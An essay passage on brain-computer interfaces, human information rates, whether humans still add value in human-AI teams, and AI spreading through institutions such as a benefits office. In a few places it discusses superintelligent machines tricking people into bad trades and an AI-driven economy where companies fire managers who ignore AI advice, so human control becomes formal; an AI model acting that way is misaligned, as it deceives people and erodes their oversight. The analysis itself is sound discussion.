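Merge Labs came out of semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders believe that no existing approach will achieve their goals. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and pick up only nearby neurons. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another company working with ultrasound, estimates that 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of the brain.

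Ultrasound can image several centimetres into the brain and pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. It detects the firing of neurons indirectly, by tracking the increase in blood flow that follows. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the resulting lag at one to two seconds, so a cursor that relied on this signal would respond well after the thought. Zhang also describes systems that both read and alter brain activity with ultrasound as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

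The skull is another obstacle, because ultrasound doesn't easily pass through it. Researchers have used the method on people during brain surgery, and on a patient whose skull had been repaired with a material that lets ultrasound through (Mineault, 2026, *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*). In June 2026, Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. This suggests that the skull may be a smaller problem than it was, though mapping blood vessels is still far from decoding thoughts.

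Merge Labs wants to get past the limits of measuring blood flow by putting proteins into neurons that would make their activity detectable with ultrasound. The company hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but points out that no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an unofficial industry tracker, listed the project in May 2026 as pre-clinical, with no human data published. The founders' launch statement, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*, calls for thinking "in decades rather than years".

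### Restoring and enhancing

Neither Neuralink nor Merge Labs has demonstrated enhancement, which would mean making a healthy person better at something than they were before. Neuralink's trials all try to restore abilities that patients lost to illness or injury, and Merge Labs has not shown any results in people.

The speeds of published implants also suggest that a healthy person would gain little from one at present. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that turns attempted speech into text at up to 62 words per minute, and another that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute. The speech implant greatly helps someone who cannot speak, but an advanced typist can already manage 120 words per minute, about twice its speed.

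Sumner Norman, a founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because technology that restores a function can eventually create new ones. That may be true of the hardware, but the two make different demands on the brain. Arbaugh's implant reads what his motor cortex learned from directing his hands all his life before the accident. No brain has had that kind of practice with an ability that humans have never had.

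### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people have much more information to send than their fingers can transmit. Zheng and Meister tried to measure how much they have, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister described the measure to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

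Take the typist who manages 120 words per minute, or two words per second. If a word has five characters, that is ten characters per second. It would be wrong to count each character as a free choice among all the keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Allowing for this, each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

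Hitting a key a little harder adds no information, because it doesn't change the text. Predictable text also helps the typist, since even experts slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Zheng and Meister's best evidence against Musk's claim that the fingers are the bottleneck comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Looking took almost as long as turning, but it should have been far quicker if slow hands were the main problem.

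Other activities give similar figures. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards takes place at about 18 bits per second, memorising binary digits at about 5, and playing StarCraft professionally at about 10. Reading and recognising objects are faster, at roughly 30 to 50. "Ten" is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister don't think this matters much, because the senses take in around a billion bits per second, and a factor of five makes little difference to a hundred-million-fold gap.

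Critics of Zheng and Meister's estimate mostly object to what it leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The implant maker Paradromics calculated that the body might add about 465 bits per second, based on fourteen groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. But most differences in joint position don't affect what a person is trying to do, and Zheng and Meister count only those that do.

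A harder objection is that Zheng and Meister measured only what comes out of people, and a faster stream of thought might be running unseen inside. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is possible and that only experiments can settle it. Zheng and Meister suspect that the feeling of a rich inner life held back by slow speech is mostly an illusion. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all at once. This plausibly explains the feeling, but it doesn't rule out faster thought.

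### Sending a book

A book of 100,000 words contains 500,000 bits, at five characters per word and one bit per character. The table shows how long it would take to send the book over several links. The number of fibres in the corpus callosum comes from Sotala and Valpola, and all the other figures come from Zheng and Meister.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send the book |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 1.5 | 93 hours |
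| Speech implant | about 5 | 27 hours |
| Advanced typist | 10 | 14 hours |
| Home WiFi | 100 million | 0.005 seconds |
| Corpus callosum | about 2 billion | 0.00025 seconds |

The last row is a rough upper limit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so 200 million fibres could carry about 2 billion if no two carried the same information.

The table compares how fast a typist and WiFi can transmit a book that already exists. The WiFi is ten million times as fast, which looks like the problem Musk described, but a writer spends most of the day working out what to say. Someone who produces 1,000 good words a day needs 100 days to write the book, and typing each day's words takes a little over eight minutes. An infinitely fast cable would save only those eight minutes a day.

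The same holds when the machine is sending. It could deliver a library in seconds, but the person would still have to read it, at roughly 30 to 45 bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

Jiang explains where the extra capacity would go by separating three things that people tend to lump together as bandwidth: how much neural activity the hardware can record, how much of that activity software can decode, and how much the person would confirm as something they meant to express. An implant might detect a word that its user was about to say but then decided not to. A device that waits for confirmation can go no faster than the user can decide, but one that doesn't wait may send things the user never chose to say. That risk is one reason for the proposed laws on mental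 privacy.

More electrodes are still useful, because decoding even a slow message from noisy brain activity can take a lot of raw data. Better recordings also reduce mistakes, and they can give a paralysed person smooth control of an arm instead of a few commands such as "left" and "stop". Jiang expects the gains to be large at first, while a device is bypassing damaged nerves, and to shrink once the main limit is how fast the user makes choices.

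Sotala and Valpola hoped that writing copied memories into the brain would let people learn quickly. Jiang doubts that this would work for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so a copy would not suit somebody else. Stimulating the brain might make practice more effective, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas would be easier to transfer.

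None of this rules out an exocortex. The limit of 10 bits per second applies to what a person does deliberately, and brain regions exchange far more than that without any conscious decision. A connection at that level could change what a person notices, and the joined economist and physicist might see something that neither would have found alone. But every healthy person already has a link of up to 2 billion bits per second between the halves of the brain, and still types at only 10 bits per second. Two merged brains with one focus of attention would probably still make one decision at a time.

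To get around this, Sotala and Valpola suggest an exocortex that runs several trains of thought at once. That could make the combined system much faster, but the extra thinking would happen in the artificial part, and the biological brain might only hold it back.

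## Whether the biological part would still contribute anything

Several writers on AI think that a person joined to a machine would soon add nothing to what the machine could do alone. If they are right, joining people to machines would delay their replacement by machines but not prevent it.

One argument that the brain would eventually contribute almost nothing starts from the claim that machines keep getting more powerful while the biological brain stays about the same. A combined system's ability depends on the total power of its parts, so the brain accounts for a smaller and smaller share of it. Once that share is close to zero, the system could do without the brain.

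Suppose a brain and a machine start out equally powerful and the machine's power doubles every two years. The brain's share of their combined power falls from half to 3% after ten years, 0.1% after twenty, and less than 0.001% after thirty-four. If the brain started out a thousand times as powerful as the machine, that would delay each of these percentages by only twenty years.

### The shrinking share

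The largest numbers come from de Garis, in *The Artilect War*. He estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, and that each connection carries at most 10 bits per second, for a total of at most 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and could switch it in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. A brain wired to such a device would do one part in 10²⁴ of the processing. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he concludes merging is pointless, because the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine.

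He expected one bit per atom by about 2020, which was far too early. His argument has a more serious problem. He himself remarked that the best supercomputers of his day had nearly reached the brain's processing rate but were nowhere near as intelligent as people, and he thought engineers still had to learn from neuroscience how to organise the processing. If so, a part with a tiny share of a system's processing power could still contribute more than a tiny share of its ability.

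The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts the argument even though he wants people to connect their brains to computers. The physicist Stephen Hawking had recommended such connections so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence instead of opposing it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), Kurzweil agreed and proposed sending tiny robots into the brain to add trillions of connections to the existing hundred trillion. But electronic circuits were already 100 million times as fast as the brain's connections, and he expected his plan to keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would eventually be 99.999…% nonbiological.

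This doesn't trouble Kurzweil, because he regards all the new intelligence as derived from human intelligence. He may be right about where it came from, but that doesn't mean humans would still contribute to it, as the case of the novelist and the chatbot showed.

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagines uploaded people and AIs in a computer network where everyone must earn the memory and computing time they run on. He estimates that a human mind would take up less than 10¹⁵ bits, but that it would need a thousand times as much for the simulated body and surroundings that kept it sane. An equally intelligent AI could do without the simulated body and surroundings. He compares the human to someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, people would first strip out most of the simulated body, then replace their own ways of thinking with programs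 bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left.

Moravec's people are uploads, whose thinking is easy to edit. Someone with a biological brain couldn't replace parts of it as easily, which might preserve more of the person but would also leave them further behind.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects people to give up biology "if we are to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems". But a component can contribute to a system without matching its speed or capacity. For example, the tenant who gave an AI agent a maximum rent supplied a single number, and it shaped every offer the agent made.

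The weak step in the argument is therefore the last one, the inference from a small share of the power to a small contribution. A better way to measure what a person contributes is to remove them and see whether the system does much worse, no worse, or better.

### The slow step

A system might do better without the person simply because people are slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI only twice as fast as any human could win at every intellectual task with a time limit, other things being equal. They also expect the speed of the biological part to hold back anyone whose brain is still partly biological.

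A formula from computing shows how much. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If human steps take up a fraction *h* of the original time, and machines do everything else *s* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If the human steps take up 5% of the time, the whole job becomes 6.9 times as fast with machines 10 times as fast, 16.8 times as fast with machines 100 times as fast, and 19.6 times as fast with machines 1,000 times as fast. Even infinitely fast machines couldn't make it more than 20 times as fast (1/0.05), because the human steps would still take as long as before.

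In a 100-hour job, the person's steps would take five hours. Machines a thousand times as fast would finish the rest in under six minutes, so the job would take a little over five hours. The person would do almost none of the processing but would be at work for 98% of that time. A rival that let machines do the human steps too would finish in six minutes. The faster the machines get, the more an owner gains by removing the person, if the machines can do the person's steps well enough.

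The limit of 20 applies only if the human steps grow in proportion to the job, as they do when a person must approve every payment. A person could instead spend five hours setting goals and rules, then leave the machines to work alone for 95 hours. At a thousand times human speed, the machines would do 95,000 hours' worth of human work in that time, and the whole system would be about 950 times as fast as a person.

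But those five hours now have to guide a thousand times as much work. At roughly 10 bits per second, the person could supply about 180,000 bits of deliberate guidance, about as much information as a third of a 100,000-word book. That could be plenty for setting general aims, but the machines would decide nearly everything about how to apply them.

### Chess teams

Chess players have the longest experience of working with machines that can beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each man could consult a computer, much as Vinge had proposed. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculating moves.

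In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers. Human-computer teams did better than the strongest machines playing alone. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at judging which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to make it search deeper. In a 2014 freestyle event, human-computer teams still won more games than programs did alone.

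The advantage disappeared over the next few years, as programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. At the highest level of correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so even a skilled human partner rarely adds enough to win.

People remained useful in chess for more than fifteen years after a machine beat the best human player, but as managers of the programs rather than as players. Then the programs improved until human help no longer made them play better. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programmers could test each change over thousands of games. People may remain useful for longer in work with vaguer goals, because it is harder to tell when a machine's judgments have become better than theirs.

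### Experiments with human-AI teams

Researchers have made the same comparison in many other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance as a multiple of how much scores typically varied. By convention, 0.2 on this scale is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

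"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

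Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The participants, the AI's accuracy and the layout of the screen were the same in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to that 95%, but the review teams did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it.

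In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The losses are therefore much stronger evidence against having people make the final decision than against using human judgment at all. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, point out that studies consistently find gains when a statistical method combines independent human and AI judgments. People may contribute more when their judgment is one of the inputs than when they make the final decision.

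An experiment with radiologists suggests why people combine the judgments badly. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a highly capable AI tool produced no measurable improvement in their work. The radiologists gave its predictions some weight, but too little. They also treated agreement with the AI as independent evidence, forgetting that both were often looking at the same information. A misleading shadow on a scan, for example, could lead both to the same wrong diagnosis.

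Vaccaro and colleagues found more promise in creative work. When the task was to write text or make images, human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.19, whereas they fell short by 0.27 when participants chose from a fixed set of options. The creative result rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person supplies the idea for a picture while the AI fills in routine detail. That division of labour will last only while people have better ideas than the AI.

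The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues re-examined them and found that a typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no practice, and participants were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Combinations did better in those conditions (0.12) than in those without feedback (−0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

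The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without it with a loss of 0.31. An explanation can make bad advice sound convincing, and people may need to see the results to learn which explanations to believe. But the gain is based on only 24 measurements, and no experiment compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't.

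What people learn may not support the case for integration either, because a team can improve when the person learns to defer to the AI. Berger and colleagues had decision-by-decision data from three of the studies, and found that participants given useful signals learned to go along with the AI where it was better.

### What stronger models change

These experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, adding a human judge to those tasks will now usually make the results worse.

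Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions, the person is right 81% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person is right in 61% of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person is right in only 4% of them. To be of use, the person would have to recognise the one disagreement in about 24 where the AI is wrong. Even doing this perfectly would raise their combined accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%.

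An extra 0.8% can matter a great deal if each error kills someone. But a real person would not perfectly identify the cases where the AI is wrong, and one mistaken override for every correct one would cancel the gain.

The change is uneven because people are still better than models at some whole jobs, as the tests at Epoch showed. In those jobs, a person working with a model should still add something, much as the bird-watchers did.

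### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reply that doesn't require people to be better at anything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every kind of work, as long as they differ in what they must give up to do it. Take a machine and a person who can both translate documents and design products:

| | Translations per hour | Designs per hour | Translations given up for each design |
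|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

The person could make either one design or 20 translations in ten hours. If they translate, they can trade 15 translations to the machine for a design and keep five. The machine receives 15 translations for a design made in the time it would need to produce ten. Both gain, even though the machine is 500 times as good at translating and 1,000 times as good at designing.

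The principle guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but it doesn't set a lower limit on wages. Nobody would pay more for the person's two translations an hour than the same work would cost by machine, and a machine makes two translations in 7.2 seconds. If machine time costs $5 an hour, the person can earn at most one cent an hour. If computing is so scarce that machine time costs $10,000 an hour, the limit rises to $20. People's wages would then depend on a shortage of machines, which every machine-builder would have a reason to end.

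Even a trade is guaranteed only if arranging it uses no resources. If a buyer needed eight seconds of machine time to explain the job and check the result, the buyer would lose by hiring the person.

Britain's working horses are the standard warning. The wage at which they could all have stayed in work was too low to pay for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who take the example from the economic historian Gregory Clark, add that trade protects the weaker party only if the stronger one can't get rid of it and replace it with a better trading partner. People do something similar when they clear a forest to build houses.

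Unlike horses, people can own property and live on what their machines earn, as in Hanson's proposal that humanity retire. That protects them as owners rather than as workers, and only while they keep the property. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that machines much more intelligent than people could trick them into bad trades until they had almost nothing left, without ever violating their property rights.

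### Checking the machines

People might also contribute by catching machines' mistakes. A second checker helps only if it notices errors that the first one misses, and copies of one AI model are likely to miss the same errors. A human brain has a different structure and history, so its errors may be different. The bird teams reached 90% because people and AI made mistakes on different pictures.

But a checker has to be able to follow the work. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and a person going through one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. A program can check every step instead. People then only have to confirm that the statement the program checked is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes expertise but very little reading.

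Human checking is easiest to defend when a result is much easier to verify than to produce. A plan for a country's economy is harder to check, because evidence that it was wrong may take decades to arrive. People's errors may also become more like AI's as people get more of their knowledge from AI. And engineers can build AI checkers that work on different principles from the systems they check. Once those checkers catch every error people would have caught, people no longer have an advantage from being built differently.

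### Skill and status

Some human roles don't depend on being good at anything. Even if hospital software correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon must still ask, because the patient has a right to decide what happens to their own body. Similarly, an election would still be necessary even if a program could predict every vote, because voters have the authority to choose a government.

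When people say what they want, they give information about their preferences and also make a decision. A machine may become better than they are at providing that information, just as a friend sometimes knows which film someone will enjoy. But the friend does not gain the right to choose for that person by predicting more accurately.

Experiments on accuracy can't detect this kind of contribution. If a patient refuses an operation that would have helped, the hospital's results get worse, even though consent exists to allow such refusals. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In those cases it makes sense to ask whether people do better with AI than without it, and in the study's data they usually did.

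Some work also survives because audiences want a human to have done it. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, but people still follow human champions. Moravec thought a few uploaded humans might make a living from "human-flavored art" in his network of superior minds. There may not be enough such work to support everyone.

The roles left for people therefore rest on different things, and different changes would end them:

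| Role | Rests on | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems that machines can't | Skill | More capable machines |
| Doing work that machines could do | Price | Cheap machine time |
| Catching machines' errors | Skill | Other checkers that catch the same errors |
| Describing one's own preferences | Knowledge | Better predictions |
| Consenting, voting or serving on a jury | Status | A change in the law, or approval becoming a formality |
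| Owning machines | Status | Expropriation or bad trades |
| Performing for people who want a human | Audience taste | A change in taste |

Roles that rest on status are safer from technical progress, but they depend on others continuing to respect them. They also take time. A patient who takes a night to think about an operation delays a hospital that otherwise works quickly. The hospital could save time by asking for consent once, on admission, to whatever its software recommends. The patient would keep the formal right to decide but would have given up most chances to use it.

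Many jobs combine both kinds of role. People want judges to reach correct verdicts, and they also want someone with recognised authority to answer for the decision. A court that defends its human judges only by their accuracy will have no reason to keep them once software is more accurate. Their authority could still be a reason, but the court would then have to explain why the losing side should accept a worse judgment because a human made it.

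## Institutions as shared thinking, with AI inside them

People already work inside courts, firms and government offices that hold more knowledge and make more decisions than any one member could. If AI takes over some of the work there, the remaining staff become parts of a combined human-machine system just by coming to work, without any surgery. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a talk that shares its title with his book, Anders Sandberg argues that this would continue something societies have always done.

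### The continuity thesis

Sandberg starts from the problem that people in every society need to coordinate to live in peace and prosper, but coordination is hard and each person can know and work out only so much. Cultures have therefore developed what he calls "cognitive artifacts", which range from queues to markets. A queue saves twenty people at a counter from arguing about who should go next, because each of them only needs to remember who is in front. Prices also reduce how much each person needs to know, but on a larger scale. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, even if they never hear about the frost.

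If Otto's notebook can be part of his mind, institutions like these can be part of how people think. It then shouldn't matter what they are made of. A clerk, a card index or a database can keep track of who owns which house, so software can take over the job without interrupting the land registry's work. This is Sandberg's continuity thesis. Software could take over one task after another until most of the thinking in the institution was no longer human.

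Critics of the extended mind would reject the premise, but software can replace the clerk whether or not they are right. A bigger difficulty is that Sandberg describes these institutions as "powered by human autonomous action". A queue works only because people choose to stand in it, and a card index does nothing until somebody opens it. Software that decides cases and places orders can supply that action too. The institution could therefore change gradually and still, at some point, stop needing people to run it. Sandberg himself expects human autonomy to become optional for producing material welfare.

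Sandberg (2014) had taken a similar view of government a decade earlier in *Smarter policymaking through improved collective cognition?*, where he described policymaking as collective thought that suffers from information bottlenecks and groupthink. His remedies included crowdsourcing and prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. Both involve more people in the thinking, which AI could instead do itself.

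### Hobbes's artificial man

People compared institutions to machines long before computers existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "Artificiall Man", stronger than the people who build it to protect themselves. He compared it to a watch that moves by springs and wheels. The state's officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, counsellors are its memory, and laws are "an artificiall Reason and Will".

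In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to corporations. He argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents, which people built for their own convenience and can't be sure of controlling. Like machines, they can be copied, and much the same kind of state works in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common. Runciman calls the resulting growth in wealth and life expectancy the "First Singularity". If AI brings another, states and corporations will already be in charge.

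*Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith's review of the book, describes the state and the corporation as two "artificial intelligences". Runciman is more careful. He thinks the state has "superagency", meaning that it can act on a scale no person can, but is no smarter than we are. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, and he designed a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge. Runciman adds that Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own. That seems slightly too strong, since Hobbes's list includes an "artificiall Reason", though this reason comes from laws that people write.

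If Runciman is right, the continuity thesis has a gap, because a state that adopted AI would be the first to have an intelligence that did not come from its members. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue instead that institutions have already been smarter than their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". But the scribe and his colleagues still did all of the system's reading and adding up, so replacing them with AI would change who does the thinking, even if the old system was more intelligent than any one of them.

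Hobbes, writing just after a civil war, thought people would accept such a creature because almost any ruler was better than endless fighting over who should rule. Sandberg (2023), in *Serf's up*, places Hobbes's state in the same tradition as the singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Both can settle disputes and enforce the settlements, but everyone has to live with what they decide.

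### Why firms exist

Sandberg expects AI to change the balance between transaction costs, economies of scale and the work of thinking. Transaction costs are what people spend on making and enforcing deals, on top of the price of what they buy. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets organise work so well that everyone could be self-employed and buy help by the hour. Coase answered that using a market is expensive, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction instead. But large firms are hard to manage, so a firm stops growing when doing one more job itself would cost as much as buying it in.

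Suppose a publisher needs a drawing that takes $100 worth of work, whoever does it. Finding and bargaining with a freelancer adds $40, while supervising an employee adds $20, so the publisher employs illustrators at $120 per drawing instead of $140. If AI agents cut the cost of dealing with freelancers to $5, freelance drawings cost $105 and the publisher closes its art department. But if AI also cuts the cost of supervision to $2, an employee's drawing costs $102 and the department stays open.

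Cheaper bargaining and monitoring could therefore make firms either smaller or larger, depending on which cost falls more. Either way, the people who used to do the bargaining or supervising lose that work.

The line between markets and states could also move in either direction. Governments pay for most roads out of taxes, partly because collecting a toll from every driver used to cost too much. Cheap monitoring and record-keeping would let a private company charge by the mile. They would also let a government enforce rules it once had to leave to custom because it could not employ enough inspectors.

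AI could also help institutions learn more from people. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a July 2025 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sandberg said that American voters send their government only about half a bit of information per second, averaged over the years between elections. A single typist produces twenty times as much. He acknowledged that governments also listen to people in other ways, and suggested that AI could give governments far more information.

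More information might not improve democracy, though. *Cognitive Democracy* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2012) argues that democracy solves problems better than markets or hierarchies because it brings people with very different views into direct contact, so that they learn from one another. An AI that interviewed every citizen separately would learn a great deal about what they already thought, but the citizens would learn nothing from each other.

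### A benefits office, step by step

Imagine a government office that decides 10,000 disability claims a month. An officer reads each file, decides, and writes a letter giving the reasons. Claimants can appeal to a tribunal, and the legislature sets the rules.

AI starts by summarising each file and drafting a letter for the officer to correct and sign. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that something like this is already happening, with people using ChatGPT to write boring reports and the bureaucrats who receive them using AI to find out whether they contain anything important. He calls the process "creeping cyborgization".

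Drafting tools spread easily because they leave the job looking much the same. Sandberg compares two medical inventions. The fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen reached intensive care units around the world in about ten years because nobody had to work differently. Keyhole surgery took a generation to spread because surgeons had to learn a new way of operating.

In the imaginary office, an officer who used to decide eight claims a day now decides 40, at 12 minutes each. That isn't enough time to read the file, so the officer, who still makes the decision, bases it on what the software includes in its summary. If the summary omits a doctor's remark on page 60, the officer won't know to consider it.

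The office then lets the software approve obvious claims and send disputed ones to people. Sandberg thinks arrangements like this could be a real improvement because they keep an office running around the clock. But somebody has to define "obvious", and the office might gradually relax the definition as the software proves reliable. It might begin by approving 6,000 claims automatically and end with people seeing only 200 a month. Those would be the hardest claims, and the officers deciding them would no longer see ordinary ones for comparison.

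Sandberg expects professionals such as lawyers and doctors to resist by lobbying for laws that require a human to give legal or medical advice. The legislature might similarly require an officer to sign every refusal. That would keep the officer employed, but perhaps only to sign. Sandberg sees this happening in drone warfare, where more and more of a pilot's job is "approving things and taking the blame if something goes wrong".

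Rule-making changes less visibly. Suppose the law grants benefits to anyone who "cannot reasonably be expected to work". Software needs a more definite test, so it gives each claimant a score and pays those above 70. That cutoff now works as the rule, although no legislator voted for it. Later the office uses the software to find which rules cause the most appeals and to draft amendments. The software can test each amendment on a million old claims overnight, while the minister can't and usually accepts what it recommends.

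Eventually, different rules might apply to different claimants. *Superjustice*, by Samuel Becher and Benjamin Alarie (recommended by Solum, 2026, in *Legal Theory Bookworm*), looks forward to law that adapts to each person's circumstances while remaining fair. This could help someone whose illness fits none of the official categories. It could also hide unfair treatment, because a claimant who learned that her neighbour had been paid couldn't tell whether the office had broken a rule or applied a different one.

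Nobody in this story decides to hand the office over to AI. Officials could keep some control by requiring reasons for decisions, as courts do. Sandberg, who is married to a former judge, told the Future of Life Institute that judges often rely on things they never write down, but that a judgment fails if its stated reasons are invalid. The office could hold software to the same standard. If the software's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant can walk a mile, an auditor can change that one fact and see whether the decision changes. The software's reasons for proposing a new rule are harder to test, since they depend on forecasts and on what the benefit is for.

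### Second-order alignment

An AI can safely do what its user asks and still make an institution work worse. In the benefits office, each claimant's AI writes the strongest honest claim it can, and appeals if the claim fails. The office's AI looks for valid grounds to refuse, because the office's budget is limited. Claims get longer, appeals multiply, and people who apply without an AI lose out. Sandberg worries about the same thing in the courts, where anyone with a grudge could have "endless lawyers in the cloud" and everybody else would need a digital lawyer for protection.

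Sandberg uses the term second-order alignment for AI that fits well with human societies and institutions, in addition to safely doing what it is asked. He described to the Future of Life Institute a disaster in which this alignment fails. Companies follow AI advice because it is good, even when the advice is to fire managers who ignore the AI. AI personal assistants arrange more of people's lives with one another. Each system serves its user well, but together they begin to pursue a goal that nobody chose, as sometimes happens in markets. In his example, the price of nickel rises until companies are mining the asteroid belt for it, and no one can explain why. People are still formally in charge, but to oppose the whole system they would have to coordinate from inside it.

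The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that people from 1800 might say the same about the present. Sandberg replied that modern values such as gender equality came from a long human argument, which people from the past could join even if they hated the conclusion. The nickel economy, by contrast, would come from interactions between programs. The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Sandberg had earlier cited the Industrial Revolution as a change that upended politics without anyone intending it, and most people still think its results were worth having.

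He hopes for a "cyborg civilization" in which superintelligence guides and coordinates people, who help set its goals and argue with it about ethics. This requires more than AI that fits smoothly into an institution, because software that helps a corrupt court process bribes more efficiently also fits smoothly.

### Collectives of people and AI

Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, think the picture of a single superintelligent mind is "almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living together. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than a lifetime. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. At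 one trillion, there would be 125 agents for every person.

Part of their evidence comes from AI models. They found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems by generating an argument between several points of view, and that encouraging these arguments improved accuracy. Other models began generating more of these arguments when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement. But all the disagreement takes place inside a machine, so it doesn't show that the group needs any people.

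The same problem affects their plan for controlling AI. Developers mostly train models by having people rate their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment", in which roles and rules constrain agents. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. By that reasoning, AI could fill all of them. Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay involved, but they don't name a role that only a person could fill.

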